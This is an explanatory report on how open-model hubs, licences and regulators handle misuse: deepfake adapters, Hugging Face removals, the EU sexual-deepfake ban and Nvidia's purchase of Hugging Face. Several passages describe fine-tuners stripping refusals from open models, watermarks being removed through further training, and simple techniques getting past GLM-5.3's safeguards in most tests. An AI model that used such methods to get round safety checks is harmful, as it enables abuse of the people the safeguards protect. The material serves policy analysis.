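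Community reports are more promising because the person reporting can describe what happened. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public place to raise suspected violations, similar to an existing question-and-answer site about open-source licences. This would work well for a dispute over a company's product, but much less well for the former colleague who receives abusive messages, who probably does not know which model wrote them and may not want to discuss them in public.

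Fingerprints and watermarks could help identify Heron. A fingerprint is a hidden feature that a developer can test for, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If an online service gave that answer to the prompt, the developer would have good evidence that the service was running Heron. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that software can detect, so it could connect an abusive message to Heron even if the developer never found the program that produced the message.

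Both are evidence of origin, not of a violation. A watermark would look the same on a real threat as on one written for a character in a novel, so someone would still have to judge the context. It also would not identify the sender. People with the weights can try to remove the marks through further training, and those planning abuse have the most reason to do so.

McDuff and colleagues expect that without better tracking, some developers will try to make models fail at forbidden tasks instead. They mention short-circuiting, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. This does not depend on catching violators, but a fine-tuner may be able to remove it, as with a trained refusal. It also works only when the request itself shows that the use is forbidden. Heron might be trained to fail at writing malware, but a request for a polite letter would not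 show whether it was going to a friend or to someone who had asked the sender to stop writing.

A developer could monitor private use only if each copy of the model sent usage data back to the developer. Users could disable this in software they run themselves, and many users who follow the restrictions would want to. For example, a hospital that chose an open model so that patient records would stay on its own computers could hardly accept one that sent its prompts to the developer.

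## What happens after a hub removes a model

Suppose Hugging Face disables the page for Heron-Scam, the scam-writing version of the invented text model Heron. Visitors can no longer find the model by searching the site or install it with one command. But if 400 people had already downloaded it, they still have working copies, and any of them can upload it again under another name.

People who think removal is futile point to those 400 copies, while supporters point to the visitors, many of whom would have used a model that was easy to find but won't search for one that isn't. The removals since 2022 give some support to each side, partly because the hubs removed very different things.

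### The first cases on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face page for GPT-4chan, Yannic Kilcher's model imitating a 4chan board, offered the model's weights and a browser demo. The demo ran on Hugging Face's computers, so it stopped working when staff blocked the model in June 2022, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Gorwa and Veale report that several well-known researchers had objected to the project, arguing that the model was likely to cause harm and that Kilcher had meant to cause controversy.

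By late 2023 Hugging Face had the content policy it had lacked in that case, but applied it unevenly. It removed several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of the company took one down, citing both Hugging Face's ban on impersonation without consent and a software project's ban on political uses. The impersonation rule applied equally to models of Joe Biden singing, but those stayed up.

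China had recently blocked Hugging Face's site, so 404 Media asked whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively for Xi's benefit. The company may simply have been responding to complaints. The takedown notice about one of the Xi models shows that somebody had complained about it, and perhaps nobody had complained about a Biden model.

### Civitai's ban and the volunteers who undid part of it

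Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people was far larger. Its payment processors did not want to be associated with nonconsensual sexual images, so Civitai changed its rules to keep using their services. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press notice *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the site would remove all the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues had counted there. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later found that the site had deleted at least 50,000.

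Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice, which other users used to copy the models. According to 404 Media, volunteers had begun organising in a chat channel earlier that month, when Civitai first said that payment companies were forcing it to change its policy. After the announcement they worked faster, downloading the models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that transferred models in batches. By July the channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and reposting deleted models.

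On Hugging Face, the volunteers gave the models generic names, so a search for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and follow a link to the new copy. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models against that website. A few had plausible innocent uses, such as mocking Vladimir Putin, whom two of them depicted, but the great majority depicted female celebrities.

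Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer. Transformer found dozens of adapters whose filenames showed they were meant for use with pornographic image generators. One depicted an actress who appeared to be a teenager. These were much clearer breaches of Hugging Face's policy than an adapter that only reproduces a face.

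After Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed only some of the models and left open the accounts of the few people who had uploaded most of them. Transformer quickly found many more models of the same kind on those accounts. The company's head of communications said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report anything they knew of. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether staff were looking for such models themselves.

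Waiting for reports works badly against people who upload models in batches and hide them. The person depicted would have to know that the archive existed, search it for her own name and report each copy. Someone who reports ten links may get those ten models removed while the account that posted them keeps adding more.

If Hugging Face had decided to keep out the models Civitai deleted, it could have caught some of the copies automatically. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of new uploads with those of the deleted models. Changing a file even slightly gives it a different hash, so the check would be easy to evade, but it would have stopped people who moved thousands of files without altering them.

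### The same accounts a year later

Transformer returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, which describes one user who had posted more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included a former member of President Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress and one of America's most senior judges. The filenames again made the purpose clear. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of the links, and the company did not comment before publication.

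The reporters also checked the accounts from the previous year. Most still seemed to exist, but some or all of their models were gone, including the one that depicted the actress as a teenager. So more of the material eventually disappeared than the first response in July 2025 suggested. But the site still hosted many similar adapters, some depicting women who had become famous as teenagers.

These reports show that Hugging Face missed obvious violations, some for months. They are less useful for judging how well it moderates overall, because reporters look for models that staff missed and can't count the ones staff removed before anyone wrote about them.

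### Image tools that run on the hub's own computers

An adapter is of little use to someone who does not know how to install an image generator. Hugging Face also hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small applications that anyone can use in a browser, often free of charge. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies, published an audit of them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

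| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tools have filters? | A language model read the source code of popular tools that produce images or video | 3% checked their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded |
| Will the models behind them undress someone? | The researchers gave nine leading image-editing models a picture of a woman, itself AI-generated, and a plain six-word request | Seven complied |
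| What do people ask for? | The researchers ran decoy image editors for a week and recorded 1,081 different requests, answering each with an error message | 73% were sexual |

The first test covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Hassan's letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website. The second test matters because the first could detect only filters that a tool's maker had written into the code, so it would miss a refusal built into the model itself. The second test's result, seven of nine, comes from a small sample, but the researchers chose the models behind the tools that Hugging Face's own ranking put first, and they did not need to disguise the request. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

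In the third test, 83% of the sexual requests, or about 650 in a week, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable, so most of the people in the pictures were not famous, though the researchers could not tell how many were real.

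Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their decoys as sexual. This is doubtful, since people whom ChatGPT had refused may have been especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool, and someone who received an error message could reword and resend the request, which would count twice. The researchers also used a language model to sort the requests and checked only some of its decisions by hand. These problems would not reduce the 650 requests to a handful, but the percentage may not apply to image editing on the site in general.

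AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publication and used some of the company's comments. In a reply that Hassan's letter relays from the magazine WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. The company said it was working on the problem but considered platform-wide filtering technically impossible.

AI Forensics responded a week later, in a 5 August update to the online version of its audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It said it had built prototype software that tests whether a Space can produce such images, and that the software had automatically found some that could. This suggests that Hugging Face could have identified the tools without reading anyone's prompts. It does not refute what Hugging Face said, since inspecting every request to 1.5 million applications is a much bigger job than testing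 each application once.

Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with tools that failed the test. Many of these are general editors that people also use to remove backgrounds or restore old photographs. If Hugging Face deleted every editor that could undress someone in a photo, it might lose most of its popular ones. Disabling each tool only until its maker added a filter would preserve the harmless uses.

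Hugging Face has more control over the applications it hosts, called Spaces, than over model weights. When it disables a Space, the application stops working for everyone, as happened with the GPT-4chan demo. Someone with the weights can rebuild the application on another site, but they have to find computing power and attract visitors again.

### A hacking model and its near-copies

The October 2026 removal involved a model with far more technical users. On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed further safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.3* (2026). Other people soon posted versions with the refusals removed.

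In early October, Hugging Face took down a model advertised for offensive hacking, probably under its rule against models designed to break into systems. No public complaint seems to have prompted the decision.

The maker was able to stay on the hub. The gated near-copy stayed up, and Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered other models it described as unrestricted, including one it had updated in the previous few days. Another account's derivative of GLM-5.3 also remained, and its creators said they had tested it on writing ransomware.

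Even a consistent policy on derivatives would have had a limited effect, because the original model was barely safer than the derivative. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the original's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. But even at the low end of that range, someone who lost access to the derivative could download Z.ai's release and get much of the same help.

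The derivative would not have been much use to a casual visitor either. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Someone who can obtain the hardware can probably also find another copy of the weights.

A general image generator may contain little or no information about the face of a minor internet personality. Removing a Civitai adapter for that face therefore takes away something the base model does not provide, whereas removing one altered copy of GLM-5.3 takes away little besides a label, because the base model already provides most of what the copy does.

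### How many removed models survive

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) has the most direct evidence that removed models stay in circulation. The researchers collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a 4chan board where people request and share fake sexual images. Links in the posts, and in guides the posts recommended, led to 4,216 models that were still available. Publishers had described 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of those were adapters for depicting a particular person.

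Almost all the sexual models (98.7%) came through a single archive of models that other sites had removed. Nearly every model there came from Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0% had disappeared from the original site at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that harmful models are hard to remove from the internet once published, and that hubs should concentrate on preventing their upload.

It would be a mistake to read the 63% as a survival rate. The researchers started with links that still worked, so a model that had vanished completely could not appear in their sample. If the percentage refers to the sexual models, it represents about 900 that outlived a deletion. How impressive that is depends on how many models the hubs deleted:

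| If the hubs had deleted | Then 900 survivors would be |
|---|---|
| 1,000 models | 90% |
| 10,000 models | 9% |
| 50,000 models | 1.8% |

These totals are invented, except for 50,000, which is the minimum number Wagner and Cetinic found for Civitai's ban. The board's users would not have posted links to every surviving model, so even the last row does not mean that 98% were gone. Some of the 63% may have disappeared because their makers deleted them.

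404 Media's count is a better starting point because it began with a list of deletions. At least 50,000 models had been deleted, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, or roughly one for every ten deletions. This is also a minimum, since the volunteers were still uploading and other sites may have held more. Anyone with the same list could repeat the search today and get a much better estimate.

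Text models may be harder to remove completely than adapters for obscure people. According to the 10a Labs figures, redistributors routinely repackage uncensored text models, so most copies remain available if a hub deletes only the original.

### Who loses access

Copies that survive a removal can be harder to find. Before the ban, a visitor browsing Civitai could come across a model of an actress, with her name and sample pictures on the page. Afterwards, they had to learn that an archive existed and look up the model there. Someone who had never thought of making such images might no longer be tempted to.

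Anyone who had heard of the archive could find its models fairly easily. Transformer's reporters said they had no difficulty finding the models, though they were not members of the community that had hidden them. The models also become easier to find over time if people post links on popular boards. Cui and colleagues found that a guide to making the images linked to places where users could find adapters for particular celebrities.

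The 4chan board is good evidence that small obstacles put people off. The software and models are free, and the guides assume no knowledge of machine learning, yet many users post a photograph and ask a stranger to do the work. If installing a model deters them, having to search for one that a hub has removed probably would too.

But people who lack the skill to make the pictures themselves can also request them on the board, where a small core of volunteers fulfils the requests. The most active produced 780 of the 24,105 images and videos in the study. These volunteers have the files and know where to look for more. Even if a removal stopped nine in ten people from downloading an adapter, it might not protect the woman it depicts, because the remaining person could still make pictures for the others.

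Banning adapters of real people would also do little for people who are not famous. They were the subjects of 55.8% of the images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified, and making one often takes only a single photograph and a general-purpose model. One open video model with many legitimate uses produced about two-thirds of the videos. Adapters mattered more for celebrities. An image generator for which people have made many adapters produced 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the others, and the researchers attribute the difference to the adapters. A ban is therefore most likely to help celebrities, who already have the most lawyers and publicity.

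Hubs might achieve more by acting against general models and hosted tools, since relatively few companies distribute them. Kamachee and colleagues found that sexual AI videos came disproportionately from a small number of models, and that people mostly got variants of those models from a few sites, including Civitai. If two or three large hubs refused a sexual variant of a video model, its users would at least have to move to smaller sites. But people may also use these variants to make pornography of invented adults, which no consent rule forbids.

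The closure of a large website for sexual deepfakes in May 2025 offers a rough comparison. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, an article in Indicator, a publication about online deception, credits the closure with helping to limit the spread of such images but says that the tools for making them are as entrenched as ever. A website that publishes images needs an audience and loses much of it when it shuts, whereas a tool works just as well for one person at home.

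### What data would decide

Most of the missing evidence is about how much people still use a model after its removal. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had an average of roughly 430 downloads each. If one of them had been getting 20 downloads a month on Civitai, and its copies elsewhere got two a month after the ban, removal would have cut new downloads by 90%. If the copies also got 20 a month, users would just have moved to other sites.

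Civitai's ban could provide a fair test because it covered models of real people but not fictional characters. Researchers could compare downloads of both kinds before and after May 2025, including downloads of every copy they could match by hash. Downloads of the fictional-character models would show how much interest in image models was changing regardless of the ban. Researchers would need records from Civitai and the sites that received the copies, and the archive is unlikely to cooperate.

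They would also have to count new fake images of the celebrities whose adapters had disappeared, perhaps on boards like the one Cui and colleagues studied. Those researchers began collecting posts in January 2026, eight months after the ban, so someone else would have to find older posts for comparison. If downloads and images both fell, removal would have protected people as its supporters hope. If downloads fell but the number of images did not, a few skilled people would be supplying everyone else, and hubs would do better to look for the accounts that serve them.

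The test for hosted tools is simpler. Hugging Face could disable a group of unfiltered image editors, or require their owners to add filters, and then check whether similar requests moved to the remaining tools. It would see only the traffic on its own site, so it would need outside researchers to find out whether people had moved to commercial services.

The removal figures that Hassan requested would help outsiders judge how hard Hugging Face was trying. To judge whether the removals worked, outsiders would also need to know how many people used each tool before Hugging Face removed it and what those people used next.

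## How governments and corporate owners shape community rules

In her letter, posted on the Joint Economic Committee's website, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to reply by 20 August 2026. No reply appears to be public, and she had no power to require one. Other governments do have such powers. The European Union has banned some of the tools she asked about, and Australia's online safety regulator has persuaded Hugging Face to change its terms for users everywhere. Hugging Face has also agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, so Nvidia may soon have the final say over its rules.

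### The EU ban on tools that undress people

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The consent rule does not cover cartoons, invented adults or edits that expose no more of a person than the original picture did.

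The law treats people who supply a system, called providers, differently from those who use one. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- the system is intended to make such material;
- the system foreseeably and repeatably makes such material "without requiring significant technical modification", and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who restores old photographs with an unfiltered editor does not break it, even if the editor's provider does.

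The second situation closes a gap in Hugging Face's policy, because an uploader cannot comply with the law just by deleting an incriminating phrase from a model's page.

The regulation's introductory notes give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and restricting use. EU law therefore gives some recognition to use restrictions, though no court is known to have enforced one in a model licence. But safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse, and an unenforced licence clause would be unlikely to meet that test.

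Politicians, not model communities, pushed for the EU's ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, left it out of its original proposal in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had made large numbers of fake nudes. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, thought existing laws went far enough.

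### Who has to obey it

The ban clearly applies to a company that sells a nudification app. It is harder to apply to a model hub, where one person makes the base model, another adds an adapter, and a third builds a tool that anyone can use in a browser. The AI Act covers providers inside and outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Its exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited ones. The likely position of each person is as follows, though no court or regulator has yet ruled on any of these cases:

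| Person | Does the ban apply? | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a browser tool that undresses people in photos | Probably | A hobbyist might argue that a free tool has not been "placed on the market" |
| Uploader of an adapter for making nudes of an actress | Unclear | An adapter does nothing without a base model, so it may not be a "system" |
| Maker of a general image model | Possibly | Weights alone may not be a "system", and adding an adapter may count as significant modification |
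| Hub that hosts someone else's tool | Probably not | The hub did not develop the tool or offer it under its own name |
| Person making fake nudes at home for private reasons | No | The AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use, though criminal law may apply |

Before the ban took effect, The Next Web reported the argument that it would miss the tools people use, which are on Hugging Face rather than in apps. This is only partly right, because the law refers to AI systems, not apps. A Hugging Face Space that digitally undresses a woman in response to a plain request is a working system with an interface, while an adapter is much more likely to fall outside the law.

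The maker of a general model could say that it trained the model to refuse and that someone else's adapter overcame the refusals. A regulator might reply that everyone knew such adapters would appear and that loading one takes a click. The outcome would depend largely on whether "significant technical modification" means training the adapter or installing it, which is much easier. The regulation leaves open developers some room because it requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. A company that has already published its weights cannot recall them, but it could clean the data for its next model.

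*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version, as if they had developed a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every conceivable misuse would hamper independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Holding whoever made the change responsible is fairer, but many of these people are anonymous hobbyists whom regulators may never find.

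A national authority enforces the ban in each EU country. In Germany this is the Federal Network Agency, which Koever says received more than 40 new positions for its work on AI. The Commission's AI Office oversees some systems instead, including those built into the largest online platforms and those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore probably handle Grok, while a national authority would handle a hobbyist's tool on Hugging Face.

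Euronews (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that national authorities can take unsafe products off the EU market. These penalties are a serious threat to a company but mean little to a pseudonymous uploader with no revenue. The ban is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

### Whether a removal notice covers a model

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can apply to a hub even if the AI Act does not. It requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone report illegal material, and to decide on each report promptly and objectively. A host that learns of illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, so it could include a model file or a Space as well as a picture.

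The two laws may therefore work together. If the AI Act makes a Space illegal, someone can report it under the DSA, and Hugging Face then has a legal reason to disable it. The report is strongest when the illegality is obvious. Hugging Face staff could test in a minute whether a tool undresses people, but they might need a lawyer to say whether an adapter that only reproduces an actress's face breaks any law.

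Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms built around user content to remove an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. In February 2026 the British government announced plans for the same 48-hour limit as the US.

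Both 48-hour rules apply to images, not to the models that make them. Suppose the page for an adapter shows a fake nude of an actress as a sample of its output. If the hub counts as a covered platform, she could use the American law to have the sample removed within two days, but the law would not require the hub to remove the adapter. Anyone could still download it and make a new picture, which she would have to find and report too. Britain has separately proposed criminal penalties for supplying AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, but that measure would not help an adult actress.

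### The French complaint about Hugging Face

At the end of July 2026, after AI Forensics published its audit of image tools on Hugging Face, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, took the matter to the European Commission, the French media and internet regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

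Within days, the Commission told the press that it was examining the findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). None of the three bodies appears to have announced a decision by early December.

One reason may be that it is unclear who should act. The Commission directly supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, while national regulators supervise smaller ones. *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque* (Bada, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search service, with 120 million European users, was about to come under the Commission's direct supervision. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below the threshold, although the legal count may include visitors without accounts. If it does fall below, the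 case would belong to Arcom or another national regulator, depending on where Hugging Face has its European base.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission used this duty against X in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes. If Hugging Face is below the threshold, regulators cannot use that duty against it. They would have to rely on reports about particular tools, and Hugging Face users can publish new tools faster than most people can report them.

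### How Australia changed the terms for everyone

Australia has gone further, with rules that specifically cover model hubs. A fact sheet from eSafety (2024), the country's online safety regulator, defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes machine learning models available and lets users upload them. These platforms have their own duties under a standard on child abuse and terrorist material and a later code that also covers pornography.

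In late 2025 Australia's eSafety regulator warned Hugging Face that Australians had used models from the site to create child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms of service to require account holders to reduce the risk of such misuse. The change appears to be the clause in its policy about what a model "could be used" to produce.

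Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders, so a fine-tuner in Brazil now has a duty that came from a regulator in Australia. eSafety had also warned a British company whose nudification services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, but that company responded by blocking Australian users.

Hugging Face must now also enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If it fails to, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The volunteers who wrote BigScience's licence could not back their rules with a public penalty like this.

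The rule has not clearly changed what uploaders do. The following July, Bouchaud and Semenzin found that hardly any of the site's popular image tools checked their output. Some of the underlying models may have refused requests involving children, but if the company had been looking hard for breaches, it would presumably have asked more uploaders of popular tools to add a filter.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

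Hugging Face's users have never owned it. Fortune (2026) reports that investors led by Salesforce Ventures put $235 million into the company in 2023, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion.

In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" where developers could choose their own models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise. It sells the chips people use to train and run models, so it gains when many companies publish models and many others use them. According to Fortune, the hub could also help Nvidia find customers for computing capacity it has guaranteed but not filled.

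Nvidia also has reasons to favour some models over others. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to control more of the software and tools AI developers rely on. Nvidia publishes its own models and supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with open ones. It could put a rival's model at a disadvantage without banning it, because Hugging Face's policy already allows staff to lower a model's ranking. Outsiders would find a small change in ranking much harder to notice than a deletion.

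Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) says it is expected to close in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that in late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key point in the distribution of AI. A separate, years-long investigation into Nvidia's wider business practices is continuing, according to Hess's *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (2026).

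The department could allow the sale on condition that Nvidia treats rivals equally, which would make part of Huang's promise binding. This would protect competing chipmakers and model developers, but it probably wouldn't help people who think the hub removes too many or too few uncensored models, because competition law doesn't cover which models a community should remove.

No change in moderation since September can be traced to Nvidia. In October, Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but Nvidia did not yet own the company, and nothing public connects Nvidia to the decision. Even with a promise to stay open to every model builder, Nvidia could host Z.ai's original model but reject copies with the refusals removed.

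### Which rules changed without outside pressure

Communities have changed important rules without a government or a business partner forcing them to. A comparison of six cases shows who wanted each change and what they could do if they did not get it:

| Change | Who pressed for it | Their leverage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub narrowed its draft malware rule (2021) | Security researchers who used the site | Public criticism |
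| BigScience banned thirteen uses of its model (2022) | Its own participants | Their part in the project |
| Hugging Face wrote a fuller content policy (2022–2023) | Staff, after users and researchers objected to GPT-4chan | Public criticism |
| Stability AI eased its licence (2024) | Civitai and people who built on the model | Refusing to host or use it |
| Civitai banned models of real people (2025) | Payment companies | Ending its payment services |
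| Hugging Face gave uploaders a duty to reduce certain risks (2025) | Australia's regulator | Legal penalties |

The first four changes mostly came from people who made, shared or studied models. They could explain what was wrong with a rule, and the site or developer needed their goodwill. The last two protect people who may never have visited either site. A woman whose likeness an adapter reproduces has no uploads to withdraw and no followers on the hub, so she needs someone with power over it to act for her.

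Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are only some of the best documented. Hugging Face had also made consent the main principle of its policy by June 2023, two years before Civitai's ban, without needing a regulator to tell it that nonconsensual sexual images were wrong. But Transformer noted that Hugging Face executives also wrote in *Teen Vogue* that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole".

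People who welcome outside pressure can take the executives at their word, since a society usually exercises that responsibility through laws. They can also cite early findings from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) that legislators were less likely to appear in sexual deepfakes if their country had an explicit law against this kind of abuse. The laws may have deterred people, but countries with such laws may also differ in other ways, and the findings concern laws against the abuse, not bans on the tools.

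Civitai is the best example for people who distrust outside pressure. Its payment companies pushed it into banning depictions even of people who had agreed to be depicted. Nobody had elected these companies, and uploaders could not appeal to them. They could next object to lawful content that merely embarrasses them.

The EU ban is easier to defend on this point because elected politicians debated it in public and it allows for consent, medical uses and safety testing. It also enforces roughly the principle that Hugging Face had already chosen, so it mainly adds a penalty to the community's own rule. The payment companies, by contrast, replaced Civitai's rule with a stricter one. Nvidia could either enforce the hub's existing rules or change them, and its promise of openness would not prevent a change.

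Outside pressure has so far focused mainly on sexual images, children and terrorism. Developers, fine-tuners and hubs still decide most of what a text model will discuss. Under the measures described here, the security teacher could still retrain Heron, the invented text model, to explain well-known attacks, and Hugging Face could still remove the result.

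## Whether separate choices add up to consistent values

Developers, fine-tuners and hub staff rarely consult one another about what a model should do or permit. Their separate choices might still add up to consistent values. Four tests help to judge whether they do:

- Agreement: different developers' written rules forbid roughly the same uses.
- Stability: a developer keeps its rules from one release to the next unless it changes its mind about a use.
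- Behaviour: models act as their developers' rules would lead people to expect.
- Procedure: community members accept the way someone made the rules as fair, even when they dislike the result.

A community can pass one test and fail the rest. If every licence on Hugging Face banned harassment in the same words, the rules would be consistent, but most of the models might still write abusive messages on request, and the community might have had no say in what the ban covers.

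### How far licences agree

In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences with use restrictions, including those for BLOOM, StarCoder, Llama 2 and a robotics platform. They sorted the 77 clauses they found into 22 types. Almost all the licences had rules on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most covered privacy, but only some covered medicine or the military.

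This agreement is about subjects, and two rules on the same subject can still give opposite answers. BigScience's licence bans medical advice outright. A standard clause that the researchers later offered to developers allows such advice if a medical professional oversees the system and the system meets any compulsory standards. A hospital whose doctors check every answer could therefore comply with the clause but break the licence.

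In 2025 McDuff and colleagues also measured how much wording the licences shared, by comparing them two at a time and counting the pairs of consecutive words that appeared in both. Some licences were almost identical, and most overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other. A 10% overlap with the closest match is not much, though they call the overlap large.

Shared word pairs are a crude measure of how similar two clauses are. BigScience's and Meta's harassment clauses have no two consecutive words in common, yet they forbid much the same conduct. The two medical clauses share the phrase "provide medical advice" but have different implications for the hospital.

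### What people add to a standard licence

The licence generator that McDuff and colleagues ran offers a better test, because it recorded what individual developers chose. People used it to make 308 licences, each with ten mandatory clauses and up to 15 optional ones. The researchers concluded that their analyses pointed to a "community-driven consensus" about the kinds of clauses developers need.

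The mandatory clauses cannot support that conclusion, because the website put them in every licence and a developer who objected to one could only go elsewhere. One of these clauses, a ban on uses in law enforcement, immigration and asylum, was among BigScience's more contested decisions.

Only the optional clauses show what people wanted. The most popular appeared in 25% of licences and the least popular in 13%. These are some of them:

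| Optional ban | Share of licences | Mandatory clause on a similar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving or misleading others | 25% | False information meant to deceive the public |
| Defaming, harassing or exploiting others | 24% | Discrimination and exploitation |
| Breaking any law | 23% | None |
| Making or spreading malware | 19% | None |
| Building military weapons | 17% | Weaponry or warfare |
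| Medical advice that no human has checked | 14% | Medical advice without accreditation or oversight |

About half of the users added no optional clauses, which lowers all these figures. The shares for all 15 clauses add up to an average of 2.8 optional clauses per licence, or between five and six for each user who added any. Even among those users, the most popular clause appeared in only about half of the licences.

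The list itself explains some of this apparent disagreement. Someone who had already banned "weaponry or warfare" had little reason to add a second ban on weapons. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users seldom chose clauses about war because a text model seems unlikely to cause one, but many users may have thought another clause already covered the subject. Two of the optional clauses concern harassment and two concern bodily harm, so people who cared about the same problem could have picked different clauses.

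The most revealing clause is the one against breaking the law. Almost all of the seven licences in the 2024 comparison had it, and the people who wrote or chose those licences were thinking about a particular model. On the website, which included the clause only if users selected it, 77% left it out. These developers probably accepted the standard text or assumed that the law would apply anyway, since it is hard to believe that so many approved of illegal uses.

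On average, ten of a licence's roughly 13 clauses came from a fixed list set by the generator's makers, so the makers decided more about these licences than users did. This may suit developers who lack legal expertise, but it means the licences agree mainly because they share default clauses.

### When developers change their licences

Three well-known licence changes show why developers alter their rules. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, the most complicated case, switched from use restrictions to an open-source licence and back, but they give no dates. Stability AI's *License Update* documents a later change in July 2024, which ended the dispute with Civitai.

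The licence allowed free commercial use up to $1 million in yearly revenue and set no limit on how many images anyone it covered could make. Stability AI promised never to ask these users to delete their images or fine-tunes unless they had acted illegally or clearly broken the licence or use policy, so its rules on harmful uses remained in force. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* lists the same licence for version 3.5, released that October.

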